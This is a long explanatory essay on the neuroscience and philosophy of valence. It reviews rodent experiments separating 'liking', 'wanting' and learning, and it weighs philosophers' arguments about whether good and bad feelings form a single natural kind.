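Other experiments do find separate coding of good and bad in the hippocampus. *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams* reports partly separate groups of neurons for rewarding and aversive experiences. Activating these neurons' cell bodies did not change where mice chose to go, but activating their axon endings in the amygdala or nucleus accumbens could. According to the review *Emotional shaping of spatial encoding along the dorsal ventral axis*, neurons tagged during aversive experiences more often project to the amygdala, while those tagged during rewarding experiences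 more often project to the nucleus accumbens.

Any two experiences differ in many ways besides valence, so a region that encodes their features would also use different neurons for them. Biane and colleagues also suggest that valence could be encoded by which neurons are active and where they send their signals. But if large groups of neurons were devoted to good or to bad events of every kind, the decoder should have found them. The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if later regions attach valence to what the hippocampus sends them. According to the review, both pathways can switch between driving preference and driving avoidance, which also suggests that neither has a fixed valence.

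Even a single bad event may not produce a single "bad" state in the ventral hippocampus. *Stress induces distinct social behavior states encoded by the ventral hippocampus* reports that after a foot shock, mostly different neurons were active when mice were aggressive toward other mice and when they were reluctant to approach them. The expected result was a common group of neurons active during both behaviors.

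### Driving approach without encoding good

Researchers can make a mouse approach or avoid a place by stimulating the cortical amygdala, which receives signals from the first relay for smell. Yet neurons in this region don't seem to encode valence.

In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026) recorded 345 neurons in the cortical amygdala of 13 mice as they smelled two attractive, two neutral and two aversive odours. Activity was sparse, with 34.5% of the neurons responding to just one odour and about 10% to two. A decoder could identify the odour from the combined activity of many neurons, but it was no more likely to confuse two attractive odours than an attractive and an aversive one. Neurons at the front and back of the region did not differ reliably in which odours they favoured.

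However, activating neurons at the front with light made mice avoid the place where it happened, while activating neurons at the back attracted them. The neurons at the front project more to the medial amygdala and those at the back more to the nucleus accumbens, which helps explain the opposite effects.

These findings are compatible because the light activates a large group of neurons together, whereas an odour activates a scattered few at both ends. Stimulation shows what behaviour a group's connections can produce, but the group may never be active as a whole in ordinary life. Researchers therefore can't infer that a region contains a valence code just because stimulating it produces approach or avoidance. Mohanta and Tye think many regions can drive such behaviour without containing one.

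One weakness of the recordings is that the mice, whose heads were fixed in place, did not walk differently on their treadmill in response to attractive and aversive odours. The odours may have had little valence for them in that situation, which would have left the neurons little to encode. The team also presented each odour 20 times in a row, and the responses weakened after the first trials. An earlier experiment that mixed the odours together found no valence code either, which makes these explanations less likely, but the lack of a behavioural difference remains a problem.

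### Modules or modes

In 2019 the neuroscientist Kent Berridge asked whether particular neurons always stand for the same valence, good or bad. If valence depends on modules, a given group of neurons produces the same valence whenever it is active, whereas if it depends on modes, the group can produce either, depending on the state of the rest of the brain. The affective workspace hypothesis predicts that valence depends on modes.

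Berridge's main evidence comes from the inner part of the nucleus accumbens in rats, where he and his colleagues inject a tiny amount of DNQX, a drug that blocks one type of glutamate signal. *Desire and Dread from the Nucleus Accumbens* reports that the effect depends on the injection site. Injections near the front make rats eat or drink much more. Further back, they mainly produce fearful behaviour: the rats cry out, try to escape, and kick up material with their front paws, as wild rodents kick sand at snakes. Injections near the middle produce both kinds of behaviour in the same animal.

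Sheila Reynolds and Berridge showed in 2008 that this gradient from desire to dread, which looks like a row of modules, can shift with a rat's surroundings. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, the zone that produced eating spread towards the back and the fear zone shrank to a small strip when the rats were in a dark, quiet place like their home cage. With bright lights and loud rock music, the fear zone spread over the front half. The same drug at the same brain site in the same rat could therefore produce eating in one setting and fear in another.

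Another drug, muscimol, which imitates the inhibitory chemical GABA, produces a similar gradient from eating to fear, but the animal's surroundings hardly alter it. The accumbens can thus behave like a set of modes or a set of modules, depending on which chemical signals researchers change, so even for this one small region there may be no single answer to which description is right.

Because the drug spreads to many cells, a flip in behavior at one site doesn't prove that any neuron has flipped. Different cells might produce eating in the quiet setting and fear in the loud one, just as a single voxel can contain two types of neuron. Researchers could check by recording the same neurons in both settings, training a decoder for valence in one and testing it in the other. If the neurons work as modules, the decoder should still succeed. If they switch modes, it should fail or reverse good and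 bad, and a valence axis found in one setting would predict valence poorly in the other.

The injection experiments also measure motivation, and a rat that eats more is not necessarily enjoying its food more. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that active fear and the urge to approach a reward depend on overlapping dopamine mechanisms in the accumbens, even though they are psychological opposites. Both make something nearby hard to ignore. Dopamine there might set how strong a motive is while other signals determine its direction. A neuron in this circuit could therefore affect how strongly a rat reacts without encoding whether what it reacts to is good or bad.

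## Liking, wanting and learning as separate processes

*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward into three processes: "liking", "wanting" and learning. An injection that makes a rat eat four times as much might make food taste better ("liking") or drive the rat to eat without adding any pleasure ("wanting"). Kent Berridge has worked on telling these two apart for more than 30 years.

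"Liking" is the immediate pleasure reaction to something, such as a sweet taste. "Wanting", also called incentive salience, makes rewards and their cues attractive and attention-grabbing. "Wanting" tends to come in bursts. After an amphetamine injection into the nucleus accumbens, a rat's dopamine stays high for an hour, but its efforts to get a reward surge only when it meets a cue for that reward. Berridge puts both words in quotation marks because he thinks these processes can occur without conscious feeling.

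Learning here means coming to predict rewards. In the standard account, animals learn from prediction errors, the differences between what they get and what they expected. Suppose a rat expects 4 drops of sugar water after a tone and gets 10. The error is +6, and if the rat corrects half of each error, it will expect 7 drops next time. Once it expects 10, the error is zero and it learns nothing more, although the sugar water may taste as good as before.

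### Measuring pleasure in a rat

Sweet tastes make babies lick their lips, and bitter ones make them gape and shake their heads. Apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. In the taste reactivity test, researchers run a solution into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube and film its face from below. An observer counts the reactions in slow-motion playback, scoring tongue protrusions and paw licks as "liking" and gapes, head shakes and chin rubs as "disliking".

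The amount a rat eats would be a worse measure of pleasure. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that a rat has to approach food and choose to swallow it, so eating also depends on motivation. Researchers therefore use eating, approach and effort to measure "wanting". They measure learning by how an animal's response to a cue changes with experience.

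Rats can learn to gape at a sweet taste they used to like, so the facial reactions aren't fixed responses to particular chemicals. It is harder to establish whether a rat feels anything, and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that science can't determine this. Berridge replies in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that we can't be certain of other people's feelings either, so demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. Still, if valence is how an experience feels, a rat's face is only indirect evidence of it.

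### Pursuit without dopamine, and with too much

Dopamine-blocking drugs did not reduce "liking" reactions to sugar, although Berridge had expected them to. Like most neuroscientists in the 1980s, he believed that dopamine produced pleasure, since animals given these drugs gradually stopped working for food, as if it no longer tasted good.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes a more drastic test, in which rats lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the accumbens and the neighbouring striatum. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when sugar solution ran into their mouths, their "liking" reactions were normal. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that doesn't act on dopamine could increase their "liking".

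Extra dopamine increases the pursuit of rewards. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) tested mice with a mutation that raised dopamine levels between neurons by 70%. On a runway with a sweet reward at the end, these mice set off sooner than ordinary mice, paused less and resisted distractions better. Their facial reactions to sugar showed no increase in "liking".

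These experiments separate learning from "wanting" less clearly. The mutant mice needed fewer trials to learn the runway task, but they may have seemed to learn faster only because they ran more eagerly towards the reward. Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that dopamine produces neither pleasure nor learning about rewards, but other researchers connect the dopamine signal closely with learning.

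An experiment with salt water separates the two better. Rats learned that a lever appearing through the wall meant a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank away from it. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, before tasting the salt again.

If past experience had given the lever a learned value of −10, that value should not have changed, because without a new taste there was no new prediction error. The rats had evidently learned which taste the lever predicted, and their bodies' current needs determined whether that taste attracted them. The experiment doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking", though, because sodium loss increases both, according to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*.

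### Small sites that amplify pleasure

If dopamine doesn't produce "liking", something else must. Berridge and his colleagues have found several "hedonic hotspots" in the rat brain, each about a cubic millimetre in size, where certain drugs increase "liking" reactions to sugar. They lie in the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum, the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula and the brainstem. Injecting opioids or orexin, a chemical involved in appetite, into some of these sites can double or triple "liking". Just outside a hotspot, the same injection may increase only "wanting".

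Murata and Berridge (2026) reported another hedonic hotspot in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*. They injected three drugs into the inner or outer part of the tubercle and gave the rats a weak sugar solution. The table shows the number of reactions as a percentage of the number after a control injection.

| Drug | "Liking", inner part | "Disgust", inner part | "Liking", outer part |
|---|---|---|---|
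| DAMGO, an opioid | 173% | 36% | 61% |
| Orexin | 183% | 49% | no clear change |
| Muscimol | 198% | no clear change | no clear change |

None of the drugs produced "liking" reactions before the rats were given sugar, so the drugs weren't simply making them move their tongues. The increases also show that the taste test can detect a rise in "liking", which makes the lack of a rise in the high-dopamine mice more informative.

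In the inner part, DAMGO and orexin raised "liking" and lowered "disgust", as expected if the two are opposite ends of one dimension. Muscimol raised only "liking", but weak sugar solution causes so little disgust that the test could easily have missed a decrease. A bitter solution would be a better test.

Hotspots seem to work as a network. Suppressing one while stimulating another prevents the increase in "liking", although "wanting" may still rise. The new experiment only weakly supports this idea. After DAMGO injections, a marker of neural activity rose in two other known hotspots, but neither increase stayed significant after correction for the 22 areas the team examined. Only the increase in the midbrain's dopamine area did, which suggests that boosting "liking" also engages "wanting".

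All these experiments used tastes, so they don't show whether the same sites amplify the pleasure of warmth, music or company, as a common currency of pleasure would require.

### Two drugs in the accumbens

Researchers can compare motivation directly with pleasure using the accumbens injections that produce eating when made at the front and fear when made at the back. In *Desire and Dread from the Nucleus Accumbens*, Alexis Faure, Jocelyn Richard and Berridge compared muscimol, which imitates GABA, with DNQX, which blocks glutamate. Every rat received both drugs at the same site on different days.

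Each drug at least quadrupled eating towards the front and often increased defensive kicking more than tenfold towards the back.

To measure pleasure, the team gave the rats a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine, which normally causes both "liking" and "disliking". Muscimol changed the average number of reactions considerably:

| Injection site | Reaction | Control injection | Muscimol |
|---|---|---|---|
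| Towards the front | "Liking" | 19.5 | 34.3 |
| Towards the back | "Liking" | 20.8 | 2.0 |
| Towards the back | "Disliking" | 12.9 | 25.3 |

DNQX changed neither reaction at any site, so its effect on motivation came without a change in pleasure. Muscimol changed motivation and pleasure together, as if it had shifted the rat along a single line from bad to good.

The team suggests an anatomical reason. Most glutamate signals to the accumbens come from the cortex and related areas, whereas most GABA signals come from within the accumbens or from deeper structures. The cortex may therefore be able to influence what an animal pursues or fears without much changing how pleasant the animal finds things.

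The "liking" result at the front is the weaker part of the comparison because it comes from six rats (P = 0.038) and a band of tissue only about half a millimetre thick. DNQX affected neurons up to a millimetre from the injection, so it may have reached both the band and surrounding areas that reduce "liking", and the effects could have cancelled out. This explanation is less convincing at the back, where muscimol reduced "liking" over a wide area but DNQX did not change it. The team tested only one dose of DNQX, but it was strong enough to produce intense eating and fear.

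### Seeking out a shock

Pursuit of something unpleasant would separate "wanting" from "liking" even more sharply. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, tried to produce this behaviour in rats. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of an electrified rod, a laser activated neurons in its central amygdala. Ordinary rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept away. The stimulated rats flinched at each shock but soon came back, and by the third day they took about eight shocks a session. They climbed over a barrier to reach the rod and worked to hear a sound they had previously heard near it.

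Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, found that activating only neurons with D1 dopamine receptors was enough to make rats repeatedly touch a rod that shocked them. These rats took about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than 2 for controls. Some never worked for the laser when it came without shocks, yet they took almost as many shocks as the others. The rats could have triggered the laser by staying close to the rod without touching it, but none took advantage of this. The laser's own appeal therefore can't fully explain why they took the shocks.

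The stimulation might have made the shocks less unpleasant. Flinching doesn't rule this out, because a reflex can persist without distress. The researchers point out that rats avoided the rod almost as soon as the laser was off, but that would also happen if the laser had been making the shocks less unpleasant. Their better evidence is that the same stimulation increased fear when they paired it with a foot shock that rats couldn't control, which a painkilling effect should not do.

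Nguyen and Berridge also argue that the shocks themselves added to the attraction, because stimulated rats touched a harmless rod no more than controls did. But the stimulated rats touched the harmless rod 18 to 20 times on average, more often than the electrified one. Sessions with the electrified rod ended after 20 shocks, which limited the number of touches. Ordinary rats also explore a harmless rod, so dulled pain could explain many of the touches on the electrified one. It doesn't explain why stimulated rats worked for sounds and sought out smells they associated with the shocks.

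Nguyen and Berridge acknowledge that the rats may have "wanted" the rod as an attractive object and not the shocks it delivered. Even so, the rats pursued the rod, and cues for it, after it had repeatedly given them painful shocks.

### Evidence from people

Dopamine receptor blockers reduce how much people say they want food or drugs, but not how much they say they like them. L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, doesn't make people report more pleasure. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give sugar and milkshakes normal pleasantness ratings, even when they are apathetic about such rewards.

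Some Parkinson's patients take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. At least 15% of them develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, which usually fade when they reduce the dose or stop taking the drug. According to Berridge, these patients don't seem to get more pleasure from the things they pursue. In addiction, cravings can also grow while enjoyment stays the same or declines.

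Robinson and Berridge also describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users felt no effect and said both buttons gave a placebo, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users likewise worked for a dose of morphine that they said was a placebo. Both groups pursued a drug without feeling pleasure from it. But if "liking" can be unconscious, as Berridge believes, the drug might have caused "liking" that they couldn't report.

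*The role of hedonics in the Human Affectome* (Becker, Bräscher and colleagues, 2019) explains why evidence from people is less precise than evidence from rats. Memory, expectations and the wish to give an acceptable answer can all distort ratings. Reward tasks usually mix wanting something with enjoying it. Scans are also too coarse to divide the ventral striatum reliably into parts with different functions. Berridge expects a human hotspot to measure about a cubic centimetre, but this is an extrapolation from the relative sizes of rat and human brains.

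### The fragmentation argument

Researchers often use valence to explain how good something feels, what an animal pursues and what it learns to repeat. The dissociations suggest that no one quantity can do all three jobs:

1. If a single quantity determined pleasure, pursuit and learning, none of them could change unless that quantity changed.
2. A change in that quantity would then affect the other two as well.
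3. Experiments can change one while another stays the same.
4. So no single quantity determines all three.

| Change | Pleasure reaction | Pursuit | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of nearly all dopamine | same | almost none | can still learn a new dislike |
| 70% more dopamine | same | more | faster on the runway |
| DNQX at the front of the accumbens | same | more | not measured |
| Sodium loss, for a salt cue | more | more | no new experience to learn from |

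The strongest evidence is for changes in pursuit without changes in pleasure. The best example of the reverse is that a drug could increase "liking" in dopamine-depleted rats even though they would not eat. No experiment in the table changes learning alone, but learning can still be distinguished from the other two processes. The salt cue separates pursuit from learned value, and a fully predicted treat can still be delicious when there is no prediction error left to learn from.

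DNQX makes a rat defend itself when there is no predator, and amygdala stimulation makes it seek out cues for shock. In both cases something other than the pleasantness of the outcome must be driving the behaviour. Lost pursuit is weaker evidence against a single quantity, because a manipulation could block the quantity's effects without changing the quantity itself. Paralysis stops an animal from pursuing food without making the food worth less, and dopamine loss might work in a similar way.

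### Is only "liking" valence?

One reply is that valence has only ever meant the pleasantness of an experience, so "liking" is valence, while "wanting" and learning are among its usual causes and effects. Similarly, fear can make the heart race without a racing heart being part of fear, and a drug that speeds up the heart without causing fear doesn't show that fear is two separate things.

This reply keeps the claim that feeling has a single dimension, but drops the claim that the same dimension determines choice. It also removes much of the evidence for such a dimension. Tye's definition of valence relies on approach and avoidance, which DNQX can change without altering "liking". Many of the neurons identified as encoding valence, and many of the value signals in studies of choice, might instead reflect "wanting" or its fearful counterpart.

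The taste test also misses some unpleasant states. A rat made fearful by DNQX probably feels bad, if it feels anything, yet it reacts normally to sugar and quinine. The test seems to measure how pleasant a particular taste is, not how the animal feels overall. Anyone who equates valence with "liking" therefore has to explain how the pleasantness of a taste and the unpleasantness of dread could be values of the same quantity.

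### Does one number still work as a summary?

Another reply is that the processes can separate but rarely do. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes "wanting" and "liking" as generally rising and falling together, with addiction the most prominent exception. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* gives an evolutionary reason from Rolls's theory. If genes specify a goal such as sweet food, the same specification can make an animal both work for the food and enjoy it. The theory therefore treats the separation as only apparent.

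Salt is a good example of the processes changing together. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that rats with enough sodium licked salty water less, and the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below its usual level when they tasted it. After sodium loss, the rats licked eagerly and the same neurons responded strongly. A single number on a scale from bad to good would describe both states well.

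How well a single number can summarize "liking", "wanting" and learning depends on how closely they correlate. If all three are measured on the same standard scale and every pair has a correlation of r, the best single summary captures (1 + 2r)/3 of the total variation. That is 87% if r is 0.8 and 53% if r is 0.3, compared with 33% for three unrelated measures. None of these experiments estimated the correlations across ordinary life, so the claim that the three "normally move together" is plausible but unquantified.

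Even a high correlation would not make the processes one quantity. A car's engine speed and road speed rise together in any one gear, but the relation between them changes when the driver shifts. Addiction and dopamine drugs seem to change the relation between "wanting" and "liking" similarly. A decoder trained on healthy people eating snacks might predict pleasantness very well by detecting "wanting", and the error would show only when it was used on someone like a patient who craved a drug but no longer enjoyed it.

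## Whether valence is one natural kind

The experiments on "liking" used tastes. Even if valence is just "liking", the pleasantness of sugar might differ in kind from the pleasantness of a joke or a friend's company.

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it reflects how the world is organised, so that what people learn about some members tends to hold for the rest. Gold is a natural kind, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one nugget knows the temperature at which others will melt. Jade isn't, because the name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and a result from one may not hold for the other. Kinds in biology and psychology rarely have a single defining property. The philosopher Richard Boyd therefore described them as clusters of properties that keep occurring together because some mechanism holds them together. Tigers are a kind in this sense, even though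 an occasional tiger has no stripes.

A natural kind need not form a single dimension. Good and bad feelings could belong to one kind without being opposite ends of one scale, just as gold and silver are both metals without being opposites.

### The case for one kind

The best-known argument for unity comes from Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland. Carruthers (2018), in *Valence and Value*, suggests that scientists now know enough about the causes, consequences and properties of valence to count it as a single natural kind, found in pains, pleasures, emotions, moods and desires. Luca Barlassina, a philosopher at the University of Sheffield, sets out the reasons behind this claim. As Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, presents them, there are three:

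1. One brain network, which includes the anterior insula, the striatum and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, is active in pleasant and unpleasant experiences of many kinds. It responds to food and money, to sight and touch, and to imagined pleasures as well as real ones.
2. The same interventions change the valence of different experiences. Acetaminophen, also called paracetamol, dulls physical pain, emotional pain and pleasure.
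3. Valence has a distinctive job. It lets people choose between things with no other common measure, such as a film and a meal, by comparing how pleasant each one seems when they imagine it.

The claim about a shared network rests entirely on brain evidence. The claim about choice rests partly on it, because Levy and Glimcher's case for a common currency relied on brain scans. The claim about interventions depends on how drugs affect people's feelings.

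The shared network is the weakest of the three reasons for thinking valence is one natural kind. Pleasant and unpleasant experiences activate many of the same regions, but researchers who compared the activity patterns within those regions found codes that were at most partly shared. A partly shared code is compatible with either one natural kind or several kinds that use neighbouring tissue.

Paracetamol is better evidence that different pains have something in common, though it can't show whether good and bad experiences do. Suppose the drug changes the rating of a burn from −6 to −4 and that of a delicious meal from +6 to +4. It could be shrinking a single scale towards neutral or weakening responses on two separate scales equally. It might also weaken distinct kinds of experience by acting on something that influences them all.

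Carruthers argues that people could not weigh the pleasure of a film against the pleasure of a meal unless the two pleasures shared a property. But things can be comparable without being alike. A haircut and a loaf of bread can be compared by price, even though studying one teaches us little about the other. The brain might likewise assign values to quite different pleasures when a choice requires it.

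Evidence that feelings add together is harder to dismiss. Shuman and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabanac in which people walked on a treadmill and rated the discomfort in their chest and in their legs. When they could later adjust the speed or slope, their choices matched the sum of the two ratings. This suggests that the two discomforts share a scale, but aching legs and laboured breathing are much more alike than a film and a meal.

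Barlassina accepts that the three reasons may not be conclusive, although he too thinks valence is one kind.

### Two magnitudes instead of one line

Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, still treats valence as something all affective states share, but he no longer thinks the brain represents good and bad on one dimension with neutral in the middle. People can still compare the two and trade one off against the other, so he suggests that "common scale" may be a better description than "common currency". He takes the phrase "common scale" from Rolls, who uses it to stress that each reward keeps its identity, and applies it to the distinction between goodness and badness.

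Carruthers calls the two forms of valence "analogue magnitudes", meaning representations whose strength stands for an amount, like the rough sense of number that lets people see which of two crowds is larger without counting. On this theory, the brain has one such magnitude for how good things are and another for how bad they are.

Whether valence has one dimension or two matters when something is both good and bad. Suppose a slice of cake has 6 units of good and 4 of bad, while a plain biscuit has 2 units of good and none of bad. On a single scale, both score +2. With two magnitudes, the cake is (6, 4) and the biscuit is (2, 0), so a person could find them equally worth choosing but feel torn only about the cake.

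Carruthers may not be able to use this advantage, because he also holds that a positive signal indicates an overall balance of good over bad in whatever the person is evaluating. On this view, the cake would produce a positive signal of about 2 and no negative one, unless the person's attention moved from the taste to the calories. The brain would already have subtracted bad from good before producing the signal, so there would still be a single quantity, one step earlier than where Carruthers looks for it.

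Carruthers separates the magnitudes on anatomical grounds. He links positive valence mainly to the ventral striatum and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), and negative valence mainly to the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the OFC. This fits poorly with his earlier argument, in which the insula and the striatum belonged to one network for both. It also conflicts with Lindquist and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which all these regions responded to both pleasant and unpleasant material. The smell experiment and the recordings from the mouse amygdala support separate codes for good and bad, but within the same regions. There may therefore be two magnitudes, as Carruthers claims, but not in the locations he proposes.

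The unity that remains between the two forms of valence is mostly functional. Both guide decisions, drive learning when an outcome is better or worse than expected, and attract attention. Beliefs also change both. A wine tastes better to people who expect it to be good, and a pain feels worse to people who expect it to hurt.

This is the sort of cluster Boyd described, but he also required a mechanism that holds the cluster together. Gold and silver conduct electricity for the same underlying reason, which makes "metal" a useful category. The wings of birds and insects do the same job with unrelated structures, so studying feathers doesn't help explain how a fly's wing works. If good and bad feelings have largely separate networks, they could resemble either case, and we can't tell which from a list of their shared functions.

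The separation of "wanting" from "liking" also counts somewhat against the cluster. Carruthers replies that evaluating something can directly produce an urge to act, without any valence, so his theory predicts pursuit without pleasure. This reply protects the unity of valence but somewhat weakens the argument from choice, because the more behaviour such urges explain, the less is left for a common currency of pleasantness to explain.

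### Valence and value as two kinds

The 2026 conference paper *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* accepts that the brain has a common currency but denies that the currency is valence. It argues that researchers have conflated two natural kinds. One is the pleasant or unpleasant character of an experience, which is partly specific to each sense. The other is value, an abstract quantity that the brain uses to compare options when making decisions.

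The paper cites several findings for sense-specific valence beyond the picture and taste experiment:

- Patches of tissue inside the nose differ in how strongly they respond to pleasant and unpleasant smells.
- Early visual areas respond differently to positive and negative material, but the difference depends on what kind of material people see.
- Colour and valence show Garner interference, which means that people have trouble judging one property while ignoring changes in the other.

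The finding about the nose is weak evidence. Its receptors respond to chemicals, and a mixture of chemicals can predict pleasantness without anything in the nose representing it. The smell of fried food becomes less pleasant after a large meal, so for the theory to hold, the nasal response would have to change too. Garner interference is more relevant, because it suggests that people don't perceive a colour and then evaluate it in a wholly separate step. But the interference could also arise while people are choosing their answers.

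The paper argues that the general signal is value because studies of "modality-general valence" and studies of value find the same regions, mainly the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the OFC and the ventral striatum. This argument has the same flaw as Carruthers's argument from a shared network, since two signals can occupy one region. The regions would also overlap if the brain computed value from valence, in which case a general form of valence would still exist.

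Some of the evidence about pain fits the proposal poorly. The brain pattern that researchers identified using burns, pressure, noises and pictures also responded to salty water, although nobody was choosing between options. A defender could reply that the brain computes value even when there is no choice to make. But the more ordinary unpleasant experiences "value" covers, the less it differs from valence.

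### One word for many things

Another objection is that scientists often mean different things by "valence". *Appraising Valence* (Colombetti, 2005) traces the word's history and finds more than half a dozen uses. The word entered English-language psychology in the 1930s as a translation of *Aufforderungscharakter*, Kurt Lewin's term for an object's power to attract or repel, so it described objects before it described feelings. Lewin's translators took it from chemistry, where valence is never negative.

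Later researchers applied the word to behaviour, feelings, facial expressions, evaluations, goals and moral worth. These uses can give a single emotion opposite signs:

| Emotion | Positive, judged by | Negative, judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | behaviour, because people approach its target | feeling, because it is unpleasant |
| Compassion | its effects, because it helps relationships | evaluation, because it responds to something bad |
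| Fear | its effects, because it helps people avoid danger | feeling, because it is unpleasant |

Colombetti's main example of the confusion is the work of the psychologist Richard Davidson, who linked approach to the left side of the frontal lobe and withdrawal to the right. He often went on to claim that positive emotions depend on the left side and feel good, while negative emotions depend on the right and feel bad. Anger doesn't fit, as Davidson admitted, and neither does contentment. Even "approach" is unclear, because someone furious with a colleague may avoid her completely and spread gossip until she loses her job, and a frightened person may run towards someone who can help.

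In research on valence in the brain, experiments on mice mostly measure approach and avoidance, experiments on rats' "liking" measure facial reactions, and experiments on people mostly use ratings. If these measures track different properties, agreement between the experiments is weaker evidence than it looks, and some of their conflicts may not be real.

Valence could still be a natural kind even if researchers use the word inconsistently. Astronomers count oxygen as a metal, but chemists can still use their own category of metals. Researchers could likewise reserve "valence" for how good or bad an experience feels and ask whether that is one kind. Colombetti agrees that clearer definitions would solve this part of the problem. She thinks a deeper problem is treating positive and negative as opposites, because "less positive" then has to mean "more negative", which leaves no room for mixtures.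 Some mixed feelings may be like a sweet-and-sour dish, in which a person can't separate the two tastes. Caring for a dying relative is hard to describe as good, as bad, or as switching between the two.

This counts against a single line more than against a single kind, since two magnitudes of one kind could produce mixtures. The philosopher Louis Charland, whom Colombetti discusses at length, argues more radically that an emotional experience has no settled valence until the person attends to it, and that the valence then depends partly on how they attend. If so, asking for a rating would help create the pleasantness that the rating is supposed to measure. Brain imaging gives some evidence against this view. Kim and colleagues found the same valence patterns for videos and music whether people were judging their feelings or the clip's meaning.

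Robert Solomon, a philosopher of emotion, objected to sorting emotions into opposites. In *On "Positive" and "Negative" Emotions* (2002), he and Stone call valence and polarity misleading tools for emotion research. According to Colombetti, they object that there are too many contrasts between positive and negative, and that nearly every emotion involves several of them. A person evaluates the situation, their own part in it and its morality, and these evaluations may conflict. In an earlier essay, Solomon also said that different contrasts are useful for different purposes, according to a review of *Not Passion's Slave* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

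Even if emotions can be sorted in many ways, some of those ways may follow a real division. A fishmonger and a zoologist may classify a whale differently, but only the zoologist's category predicts that it feeds its young on milk. Solomon and Stone's case would be stronger if no contrast between good and bad feelings predicted anything beyond itself, but they don't quite claim this. Colombetti notes that they call the game of opposites pointless yet advise researchers not to abandon such distinctions.

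Shuman and colleagues describe two levels of valence, with many separate evaluations feeding into one overall feeling. Their account therefore allows for both varied evaluations and a single scale. They cite a study of everyday life in which people's evaluations of their situation predicted how pleasant they felt later, though the relation varied a great deal from person to person. If that is typical, the overall feeling may be a real quantity, even though people combine their evaluations in different ways to produce it.

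### What pleasures have in common

The oldest argument against a single kind is that pleasures don't seem to have any feeling in common. Aristotle thought that there were as many pleasures as pleasant activities, and eating a favourite food feels unlike talking to a friend. The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in 1963 that a pleasant activity is not an activity plus a feeling of pleasure. On his view, there would be no separate feeling of pleasure for a brain scan to detect.

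Ben Bramble's 2013 paper *The Distinctive Feeling Theory of Pleasure* defends the unfashionable view that all pleasant experiences are pleasant in the same way. The objection, which Barlassina retells as a joke in *Valence*, is that smelling flowers does not give the same pleasure as an orgasm.

Bramble's answer is less absurd than the joke makes it sound, because the two experiences could share one component even though they differ in intensity, in bodily sensation and in what they are about. People would find that component hard to notice if they never felt it on its own.

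Pleasures might also share a dimension without sharing a common feeling. A red lamp and a blue lamp can be equally bright, although no sensation of pure brightness is present in both. If pleasantness is like brightness, a search for the common feeling would fail even though pleasures vary along a common scale. Introspection is therefore poor evidence for either side. It still provides some evidence against a common scale, because people can match the brightness of two lamps fairly easily, but few would know how to match the pleasantness of a good lunch with that of a sister's wedding.

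*Pleasantness of a Different Kind* (Walicki, 2026), an undergraduate research project at Temple University, argues that valence comes in different kinds. It replies to three arguments that valence is uniform, then bases its own argument on complex emotions, drawing on theories in which emotions integrate several processes.

Guilt and nausea are both unpleasant, but guilt requires thoughts about what one has done and to whom, while nausea requires no thoughts. If those thoughts are part of guilt's unpleasantness, it differs in kind from the unpleasantness of nausea. If they only cause it, the two states could be unpleasant in the same way and to the same degree, as two rooms can be equally warm when one has a fire and the other a radiator. The view that all unpleasantness is of one kind therefore requires the thoughts to be only causes. Guilt is complex and feels different from nausea, but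 neither fact shows that the thoughts do more than cause its unpleasantness.

### Goodness and commands

Philosophers who accept that valence is a single kind disagree about what it is. According to evaluative theories, an experience is unpleasant because it represents something as bad. A toothache, for example, represents the state of the tooth as bad. This requires no concept of badness, so animals can have such experiences too. According to imperative theories, an unpleasant experience is a kind of command. In the version Barlassina developed with Max Khan Hayward, the command is about the experience itself, so a toothache amounts to "less of me" and the taste of a biscuit to "more of me".

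Each side offers counterexamples to the other's theory. Barlassina describes someone who wakes up miserable about nothing in particular, so the misery seems to have no object to represent as bad. Carruthers answers that the person notices that nothing seems good, and this itself seems bad. Carruthers's own counterexample is people who can't stop looking at a gruesome accident, even though a command for less of the experience should make them turn away. He also argues that if valence were a command, its signals should be found near the brain areas that plan movement, but they are found in areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). An imperative theorist could answer that a command to change an experience needn't be stored next to commands to move an arm.

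Both theories tend to presuppose that valence is uniform because of the question they begin with. Barlassina asks what must be added to a neutral experience, of any sort, to make it pleasant or unpleasant. The answer has to apply to orgasms, pride and relief alike, so it will be one type of content for all of them. The success of either theory is therefore not evidence that valence is uniform. If valence were not uniform, evaluation might explain why guilt is unpleasant while a command explains why an itch is, and each theory would be right about some experiences.

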